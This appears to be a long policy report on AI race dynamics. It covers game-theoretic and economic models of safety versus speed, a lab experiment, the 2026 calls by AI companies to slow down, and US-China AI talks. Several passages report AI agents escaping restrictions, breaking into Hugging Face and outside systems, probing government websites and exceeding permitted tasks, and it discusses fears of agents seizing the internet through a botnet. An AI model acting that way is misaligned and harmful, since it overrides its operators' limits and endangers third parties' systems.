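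More surprisingly, the race in the model is always safest when teams don't know where they stand. Giving up some safety then raises a team's chance of winning only a little. But a team that knows its rival is just ahead can win with a small cut in safety. When enmity is low and skill matters little, full information can be safer than private information, though ignorance is still safer than either. Taken literally, the finding about ignorance would be an argument against intelligence agencies tracking foreign AI projects. But the teams in the model choose only once, so they cannot use what they learn to respond to each other.

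### Three games that call for different policies

Game theorists have names for three simple situations that two rivals might be in. In the tables below, countries A and B can each be careful or race. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's. The payoffs show only how each country ranks the outcomes.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each country does better by racing whatever the other does.

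| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both held back. Trust does not help, because a government that is certain its rival will hold back gains the most by racing. The governments have to change the payoffs, for example with penalties, or by dealing with each other so often that a government that cheats loses future cooperation.

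In a game of chicken, named after drivers who steer at each other to see who swerves, both sides do worst if both race.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country wants to race if the other gives way, and to give way if the other races. A government can gain by convincing its rival that it will never stop racing, but if both do this, they end up with the disaster. The advice here is to keep a way of backing down and to be careful about publicly vowing to win no matter what.

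A stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both countries would most like both to be careful, and each would race only if it feared the other would. They need good evidence of each other's intentions rather than penalties. Whether governments could get such evidence about AI depends on verification.

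How dangerous a government believes AI to be helps determine whether it would stop racing if its rival did. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, find that when the risk of disaster is low relative to the profits from further development, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops too, as in a stag hunt. If one government thinks the risk is low and the other thinks it is high, reassurance would fail, because the first would want to race even if it trusted the second to stop.

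### When a leader will slow down

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), models two AI firms that can slow down, speed up and respond to each other over time. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, assume that knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at a steady speed. Whenever the most capable AI is ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, whichever of them built the AI. The economists think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

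The outcome depends on the danger of racing, expressed as a single constant rate called the effective hazard. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at a rate β. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction *g* of the fastest possible speed of AI development.

| Effective hazard | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
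| Between the two limits | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

For illustration, the paper sets α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which gives limits of 0.5 and 1. If safety knowledge advanced faster, at *g* = 0.9, the limits would fall to 0.1 and 0.2. So safety research makes each model safer and also makes rivals willing to hold back at lower levels of danger, because they give up less growth by doing so.

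Between the limits, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 0.9, both firms would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down while its rival never does earns about 1.5 percent less than it would by racing. That small loss is enough to make racing the best reply to a rival that races.

Even a leader that expects cooperation does not always slow down. If its AI is only a little ahead of safety knowledge, the leader pauses, lets the follower catch up, and then both advance together. If its AI is far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth during a long pause and its existing AI would remain dangerous in the meantime. This suggests that a pause is easier to arrange early.

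Secrecy makes restraint harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. The longer the delay, the bigger the lead a cheat can build. When the hazard is in the middle range, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. However long the delay, pacing fails at a low hazard and survives at a high one. The middle case matters in practice because METR's study of Anthropic covered three models the public had not seen.

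The two models concern different situations, so this does not contradict the finding that ignorance is safest. Teams that choose only once can use information about a rival to take more risk than it does. If firms choose repeatedly, they can also use the information to respond when a rival speeds up, and a rival that expects this response is deterred. AI developers make many decisions over several years, so the case for openness looks stronger.

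Openness can still backfire in the model in *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops cannot start again. If each firm can quickly see whether the other has stopped, each would prefer to stop second, and both may keep going while they wait. The outcome also depends on trust, which Fudenberg and Koh use to mean a firm's belief that its rival is rational and not the kind that never stops. With low trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With moderate trust, both might stop at once or both might race to disaster. In that case, somewhat faster detection can make it impossible for both to stop at once, while even faster detection makes it possible again.

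### How much each cause of racing contributes

The economist Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to quantify the causes. He models three laboratories during the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If one rule held them all to the pace that is best for the three together, they would take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

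A laboratory in this model accepts a month's delay only if the delay removes enough danger. For a racing laboratory, the required cut in accumulated hazard is

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

*N* is the number of laboratories and *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount the future. κ measures how much an earlier finish improves a laboratory's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, κ = 7.5 percent and π = 0.5, the total is about 8.3 percent a month. Under the common rule, a month's delay would be worthwhile for a cut of only 0.25 percent.

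This difference arises because laboratories compete for the prize and because each counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds, although a catastrophe hurts them all. The two causes reinforce each other, so how much of the difference each appears to explain depends on which one Gan removes first. The table gives the share of racing's extra catastrophe risk that comes from the contest for the prize.

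| Order of removal | Racing risk of 75% | Racing risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The contest matters a great deal in every column, but on average it is the larger cause only if the danger is very high. Gan calls his numbers illustrative, and they partly reflect his assumptions. He took the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would use half their compute for research. If the racing risk is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest reproduces that split. In surveys he cites, AI researchers typically estimate the risk at 5 to 10 percent, though not for a full-speed race.

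In Gan's model, the risk rises with the number of laboratories, from 53 percent with two to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four or five. A related model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a different assumption about resources. As Gan summarises it, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers shifts spending from safety to speed, whereas in his own model each new laboratory brings its own compute.

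If only one of three laboratories slows to the common pace, the other two cut their research only from 50 to 35 percent of their compute. The risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for everyone would achieve. If every laboratory instead raises its safety share from 5 to 25 percent of compute, without a limit on speed, the risk falls only to 54 percent, and the laboratories use part of the added safety to go faster.

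Publishing all research immediately would also end this race, because nobody could get ahead. But it would poorly suit a government worried about China, since Chinese developers could read the research too. Gan's model doesn't include foreign rivals.

### An experiment on falling behind

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online, and their main analysis covers 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with another.

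In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also earned more immediately, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent and 2 against an Unsafe one, while Safe earned 1 and 0.6 respectively. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last, for an average of nine rounds. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

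Unsafe choices carried a private risk for the winner, who could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players who lost the race could not suffer a setback.

The payoffs explain why Unsafe was tempting. The table shows a player's expected earnings over nine rounds, calculated from the rules, if neither player changes their choice.

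| Player's choice, opponent's choice | Maximum risk 10% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe, Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe, Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Safe, Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent there was no dilemma, since two Unsafe players did slightly better than two Safe ones. With 60 or 90 percent, the payoffs in the table formed a stag hunt. But players could mix their choices across rounds, and a single Unsafe round was enough to beat an opponent who always played Safe. Even in the 90 percent group, a player who chose Unsafe in one round out of nine would earn an expected 99 units against such an opponent, compared with 59 for a tie.

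Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before collecting data: that people would play Unsafe less often at 90 percent than at 60, and that a separate test of people's taste for gambling would predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time in both groups.

The researchers added the 10 percent group later, and it chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time. (One figure's caption reverses this difference.) The difference is fairly small, about a third of a standard deviation. The groups were also not alike, since South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 and 43 percent of the other two. Once the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for gambling, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

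The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. After an opponent played Unsafe, the odds that a player did so were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the analysis. Doubling the odds would take a player from choosing Unsafe half the time to choosing it two thirds of the time. But some pairs may have been more reckless from the start, and in an analysis that allows for this, the factor drops to 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance.

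The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker, and too weak to justify the word "Drives." When both players had just played Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. This result is barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. For players who had just played Unsafe themselves, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those ahead more likely to play Unsafe again.

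Fernández Domingos and Han say that they found these patterns by exploring the data after their predictions had failed, and that the patterns do not prove cause and effect. The experiment also had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made anyone less careful. Governments also have advisers, more time, and much more than £2 at stake. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads by imitation, but provides little evidence of how a state would react to falling behind.

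### How well the models fit states

The models treat each competitor as a single decision-maker, but the United States has several frontier developers that compete with one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with several rivals has to keep each of them from overtaking it, so its safety is the smallest value of Δ/*e* among them. Suppose an American company leads its nearest Chinese rival by 0.3 with enmity of 1, and leads another American company by 0.05 with enmity of 0.5. Δ/*e* is 0.3 for the Chinese rival and 0.1 for the American one, so the leader's safety is 0.1, and doubling its lead over the Chinese rival would not raise it.

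There is also no obvious finish line. The several AI contests Kahl describes can go on for decades, and a country that loses one can still do well in another. That should lower enmity, and it gives both sides a reason to protect their future dealings. A model with a single winner fits better if AI research becomes self-sustaining and a short lead turns into a lasting one. The incentive to cut corners on safety would then be strongest.

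An accident may also hurt the country that causes it more than it hurts that country's rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is equally bad for everyone. If an accident instead ruined only the leader's project, and the follower valued this outcome at 0.5 instead of 0, the follower would have more reason to hold back and let the leader take the risk. With a gap of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the same steps as before give a leader's safety of (0.2 + 0.5)/(1 + 0.5), or about 0.47, compared with 0.2 in the original model.

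Local accidents should therefore make a race less reckless, but the experiment suggests this effect is limited, because people still chose Unsafe more than half the time even though the accidents were entirely private. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped models was a fairly local accident, while a superintelligence that nobody could control would be a shared disaster. Governments probably have most to gain from cooperating to prevent shared disasters, because neither can protect itself through its own caution alone.

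### When a larger lead buys safety

Some people who worry about AI safety support export controls because a larger American lead would leave more time for testing. Under the formula Δ/*e*, a larger lead does lead to more safety, as long as enmity stays the same. But trying to hold a rival back may also make it more hostile.

| Situation | Gap Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the controls | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
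| Controls widen the gap, little resentment | 0.15 | 0.6 | 0.25 |
| Controls widen the gap, strong resentment | 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.17 |

A growing lead improves safety only if it grows by a larger percentage than enmity does. Nobody has measured enmity in this sense. China's bans on mineral exports show that it will retaliate against controls, but they don't show that it would accept a greater risk of disaster to stop an American victory. A lead gained through better research at home seems less likely to raise enmity than one gained by denying technology to a rival, though a rival that fears American dominance may resent both.

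The leader must also be willing to use up its lead on safety. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, it always is, because winning with an unsafe AI is worth little to it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader slows down only by letting the follower catch up, and it refuses to do so if its AI is already far ahead of safety knowledge. A government that wants dominance will find this hard, since each month it spends on precautions shortens the lead it is trying to keep.

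Rivals can also raise safety by making defeat less costly. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, consider companies that promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profit from AI. If the winner gives a share τ to good causes, the enmity that matters for the race falls from *e* to

*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*),

where *d* measures how little the companies care about those causes, from 0 (as much as about their own profits) to 1 (not at all). With *e* = 1, half the profits pledged and *d* = 0.4, enmity falls to 0.625. A leader with a gap of 0.2 would then choose a safety of 0.32, up from 0.2. Bova and colleagues find that companies often gain from such a promise themselves, most of all when the race is dangerous.

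Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose an agreement to share the benefits of superintelligence, which could work in the same way between states, but only if the rival believed the promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winning company might become powerful enough to escape its commitment, and no court could force a winning state to keep its promise.

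## The 2026 calls to slow down and the objection that China would not

In 2026 several American AI companies paused some of their own work and asked the government to make their competitors slow down too. President Trump objected that this could let China overtake the United States. As of 4 December 2026, the companies had signed a voluntary accord, but Congress had not passed a law to slow AI development.

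### From a dropped pledge to the August pauses

Anthropic's original safety policy committed it to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. A new version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Opponents of a slowdown later made the same argument about China.

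In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that during tests its models had got into the systems of three outside organisations. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also probed American government websites.

The same month, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. It had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The employees wrote that AI companies believed they might be close to automating AI research, with effects that were hard to predict. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), they wanted the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated research through international coordination. This would make a slowdown possible, but the employees did not ask for one immediately.

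OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said at the end of the month that it had paused its riskier training exercises for several weeks and stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities.

### Amodei's three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a more capable group of agents with similar aims could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the internet with a botnet,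 a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He believes current models can. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to check, without halting training altogether. He proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

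1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check its training methods, report incidents and verify that it keeps its promises. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Parts of this step need government support because they are legally difficult.
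3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, because otherwise Chinese projects that have not slowed down "will pull ahead" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). He therefore wants to make that lead as large as possible. His requests to Washington include blocking sales to China of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and acting against smuggling and remote access (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Washington restricted remote access two months later.

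Amodei's third step also needs China's cooperation, which is the weakest part of his plan. In KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricts China's access to compute. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman accused Amodei of "fearmongering", and the state newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

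### Trump's reply and the White House accord

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with Amodei within hours, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the general direction. Two days later Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026) reports that he also insisted on keeping the American lead. He used the slogan "whoever wins AI wins" the same week.

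In a second post, quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*, Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever requested regulation that would bankrupt them. David Sacks, by then co-chair of Trump's science and technology council, later made nearly the opposite complaint. In Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, he calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones cannot. Such rules would protect Anthropic from competition rather than bankrupt it.

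Competition law is another obstacle. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's company, formerly xAI), alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI development. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the supposed victims as paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. Whatever a court decides, the suit gives companies a reason to prefer a law to a private agreement.

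Later in September, after another agent got past its internet restrictions, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models until it had better safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted tasks during internal tests.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Like Amodei's first step, it brings in outsiders, but it does not limit the speed of development.

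### The proposals of 30 November

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic had postponed the first and most expensive stage of training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that Anthropic wanted better safeguards before starting and that no safety incident had caused the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were to follow. Smaller research projects continued.

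Amodei now wanted Congress to require risk assessments, independent audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI's self-improvement and limits on the pace of the most capable models. *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, from UA.News' Chinese edition, describes two waiting periods. A company would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to improve the next one, with limited exceptions for safety work. For the first 14 days after training any model, the company could not use it at all for research that increases capabilities. These waiting periods address the feedback loop that worries Amodei most. Delaying only the public release would not, because the company could still use the model internally.

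Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied within hours and proposed a cap on how much more intelligent than people an AI may be. A company would have to prove its safeguards before moving to the next level, starting by showing that people can see and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI suggested measuring intelligence by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

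Amodei would let a regulator block a model. OpenAI did not say what role the government should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells more chips when companies train more models, rejected the idea that the industry needed to slow down. At the start of December, Ya Libnan reported that 11 weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay with "no new laws, no real enforcement".

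### Why a slowdown might only help China

Amodei himself had earlier argued against slowing down. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, he called stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He said that if every company in the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going, and nobody could make them stop.

This is a serious problem for his later plan, as some arithmetic shows. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead and Chinese developers keep going at their usual speed. If the Americans work at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so the Chinese draw level after 14 months. In that time the Americans make seven months' worth of their usual progress and gain seven months for safety work. At quarter speed, the lead would run out sooner, but the Americans would gain the same amount of time. Whatever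 the speed, democracies can gain no more time than the length of their lead before they fall behind.

Amodei hopes for "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites Epoch AI to put the average American lead at about seven months, and adds two months for models that American companies have not released. A nine-month lead is still too short for the delay Amodei wants. Anthropic has argued that tighter controls on chips and copying could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months, which would be enough.

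Losing the lead could also make AI less safe. Chinese developers publish most of their best models, so if theirs became the most capable, anyone with enough hardware could run the world's most dangerous AI with its safeguards removed. The American government would also have less influence over how others develop AI.

Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Bauschard, who criticises the idea of an AI race, also accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it.

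It is still unclear whether China would refuse to slow down. The official replies in September did not offer a Chinese pause, but they mostly objected to the restrictions on China. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* quotes China Daily's complaint that the companies wanted "to blunt China's AI advance". The newspaper also called for cooperation on risks neither country could manage alone. Chinese standards officials have warned that AI may go beyond human control.

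Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, but that the threat of "throttling" could secure a mutual one. Under Amodei's plan, China would cooperate while the United States kept its lead as large as possible, which is close to the deal Salib thinks China would reject. China might refuse that plan and still accept a more equal one.

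### Whether giving up safety rules buys a lead

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, rejects the objection's premise that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety rules to develop AI faster. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* he calls this belief the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that it makes sense only if speed brings a lasting lead, rules slow development a great deal, and the lead is worth more than the safety given up.

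Abiri considers all three assumptions false. He notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from nine to two percent in 13 months, so a country may permanently weaken its safeguards for an advantage that lasts only months. He argues that clear rules can help business by reducing uncertainty, and credits environmental standards with helping to create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. He expects deregulation to make a country less secure, first through cyberattacks and disinformation, later through biological weapons that are easier to build, and eventually through the use of AI systems that nobody can control. When each country deregulates because the other might, both become more vulnerable.

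This is a good answer to people who want to scrap testing or incident reports because of China, but a weaker answer to the objection against a deliberate slowdown. A testing rule may cause little delay if companies plan for it, but a rule that makes them wait 60 days before using a new model for research is meant to delay them. Short leads also support the objection, because a country only a few months ahead can quickly lose its position by waiting. Later measurements suggest that the gap has not continued to close, since American models were still four to eight months ahead in 2026.

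Abiri's argument about security has a similar limit. An American rule can stop an American company from releasing a model that helps people make biological weapons, but a foreign company could still publish a comparable model later. The rule would still give defenders more time, at most until foreign companies catch up.

### Whether slowing American work also slows China

ChinaTalk questions the assumption that China would keep its present speed. It compares Chinese developers to cyclists who save effort by riding in the leader's slipstream. The developers distil American models, use methods that American companies have already tested, and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to follow.

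The estimate starts from compute, of which the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress thinks this should produce a 13-month lead, and estimates that Chinese laboratories recover about six and a half of those months through distillation. The ChinaTalk writer suspects that all forms of following together save somewhat more time, and concludes that China would be 13 to 14 months behind without them.

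The same figures suggest that limits on compute would shrink the American lead less than people expect. Sixteen times as much compute is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount, it adds a little over three months. American laboratories that gave up half their compute would therefore lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk expects limits of this kind to erase part of the lead but probably not all of it.

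Delaying releases might preserve the American lead over China or even widen it. If following American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model back for another six, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it. But according to the article, this would not slow the growth of capabilities. The companies could keep using the models internally to build better ones, so the argument works best for a measure that does little to limit AI speeding up AI research.

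It works less well for a long pause in training. Chinese developers could keep learning from the models American companies had already released, and would run out of examples only as they neared the frontier. The estimate of six and a half months also rests on little evidence, mainly DeepSeek's experiments with R1.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences against copying have cut the data available to copiers by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If American defences like these last, China should fall further behind, which would leave more time for safety. But Chinese developers would then depend less on new American models, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

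Zilan Qian, a researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, thinks the size of the lead may not settle whether the United States slows down. She asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that Americans keep finding new reasons to fear China, such as its engineers or its electricity, even though neither removes its shortage of advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. If no lead is large enough, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulation. But Qian's evidence is about frontier AI, and a government that fears Chinese factories or weapons may have other reasons to want a large lead.

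### The cost of unsafe AI at home

Racing ahead with unsafe systems can also damage the country that builds them. American models broke into an American company and probed American government websites without Chinese involvement. Poor security could also end the American lead. If spies stole the weights of the best American model, China would have it immediately, whereas a six-week delay would shorten the lead by at most six weeks. During its pause, Anthropic moved sensitive models to isolated computers and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws. Amodei had earlier called selling American chips to China a greater threat to American leadership than a state safety law.

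Safer American models would not protect the United States from an accident in a Chinese laboratory, and a botnet that started there could do just as much damage. The incidents so far have also been fairly mild. Amodei acknowledges that nobody was hurt at Hugging Face and that the economic damage was minimal. His case depends on a forecast of much worse incidents within a year, a forecast Trump does not believe. Security work justifies a short pause better than a long one, because a company can repair known flaws in weeks but may need years to learn how to control a much more capable AI.

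### Rival companies and rival states

The people who made these decisions usually gave reasons, and they did not all blame the same competition.

| Decision in 2026 | Main reason given | Rivalry cited |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its pledge to pause alone (February) | Less careful developers would set the pace | Companies |
| Employees ask for a way to pace AI (July) | Automated research could speed up progress | None as a cause; they want international coordination |
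| OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training (August) | Safety and security after the summer incidents | None |
| Amodei proposes pacing (12 September) | Faster progress and the Hugging Face attack | Companies as a cause of risk; China as a limit on slowing down |
| Trump rejects a slowdown (14 September) | China could overtake the United States | States |
| OpenAI pauses again and shelves a model (late September) | Agents exceeded their limits | None |
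| The White House keeps its accord voluntary (29 September) | Trump would never "stifle" AI | States, in Trump's earlier posts |
| Anthropic delays its next model (30 November) | Safeguards were not good enough | None |
| OpenAI proposes shared limits (30 November) | Careful companies would lose to reckless ones | Companies |

The companies mostly blamed one another, and Trump blamed China. Amodei wrote of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives". Anthropic's decision in February, the one clear weakening of a precaution in the table, followed from the same concern about competing developers. Some of those developers are Chinese, but Anthropic's closest competitors are American. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the closest competitor determines how cautious a leader can be without losing its lead.

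The American government could deal with much of that competition by law, because it has authority over every American company. Rivalry with China has mattered mainly because Trump has given it as his reason for not doing so. A company may therefore cut precautions because of a competitor in the same city, while the government cites China as the reason not to stop either of them.

Competition between companies also affects Chinese developers. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his skills within a year. He keeps working on it because "other companies' models would develop all the same". He also says he does not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, so distrust of a US company gives him a second reason to continue.

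A company's stated reasons for slowing down are limited evidence of its motives. Reed Albergotti of Semafor argues that slowing down would suit the laboratories because each new model costs much more than the last. Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion on the stock market 11 days before it announced its delay, and its shares rose 16 percent on the day of the announcement. Other good news that day may explain part of the rise, but investors did not clearly object to the delay.

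### How long the companies paused

The pauses show that companies can stop some of their work in the middle of a race, at least for a few weeks.

| Company | What it paused | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run | On hold until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier training exercises | Several weeks |
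| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September; end date not announced |
| Anthropic | The first stage of training its next flagship model | At least six weeks, until January |

OpenAI's September pause probably lasted at most about two months, because Mowshowitz's *AI #196* records that the company had released Astra 6.2 by late November. Every pause was much shorter than the American lead, and no Chinese developer overtook the United States.

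This was an easy test for supporters of a slowdown. Each company stopped only part of its work, usually while competitors continued, and both released new flagship models in September. Ya Libnan, citing Axios, reports that many employees at both companies now believe their most powerful internal models are too dangerous to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Amodei has said Anthropic will extend its delay if he is not satisfied with its progress on security by January.

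## The talks between the United States and China, 2024 to 2026

A slowdown in AI development that lasted longer than the American lead would need China's cooperation. The two governments first held official talks on AI in May 2024 and did not hold a second session until September 2026. As of 4 December 2026, they had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious AI incidents. American officials say the two presidents also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. Neither country has accepted a limit on the AI it may build.

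| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised misuse of AI, including by China | Objected to American restrictions on its AI industry |
| Lima, November 2024 | People must control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Much the same |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trump mentioned shared safety standards | The two governments will hold a dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and an incident channel | An "AI Dialogue" and an incident channel |
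| Shenzhen, November 2026 | People must be involved in military decisions; "joint guardrails" to follow | The two countries should ensure that AI stays under human control |

### From Geneva to Washington

The Geneva talks went badly because the two delegations wanted to discuss different things. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that the Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign-policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that Beijing seemed to treat the talks partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had with earlier climate talks. The delegations issued no joint statement and did not meet again while Biden was president.

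Biden and Xi made more progress in Lima in November 2024, when they agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither side gave up much, since no government wants to hand its nuclear arsenal to software. They also had no way to check each other's command systems.

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI but gave no date. The United States had issued no similar statement a week later, when CSIS published *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Trump's trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the two sides had not discussed export controls on chips.

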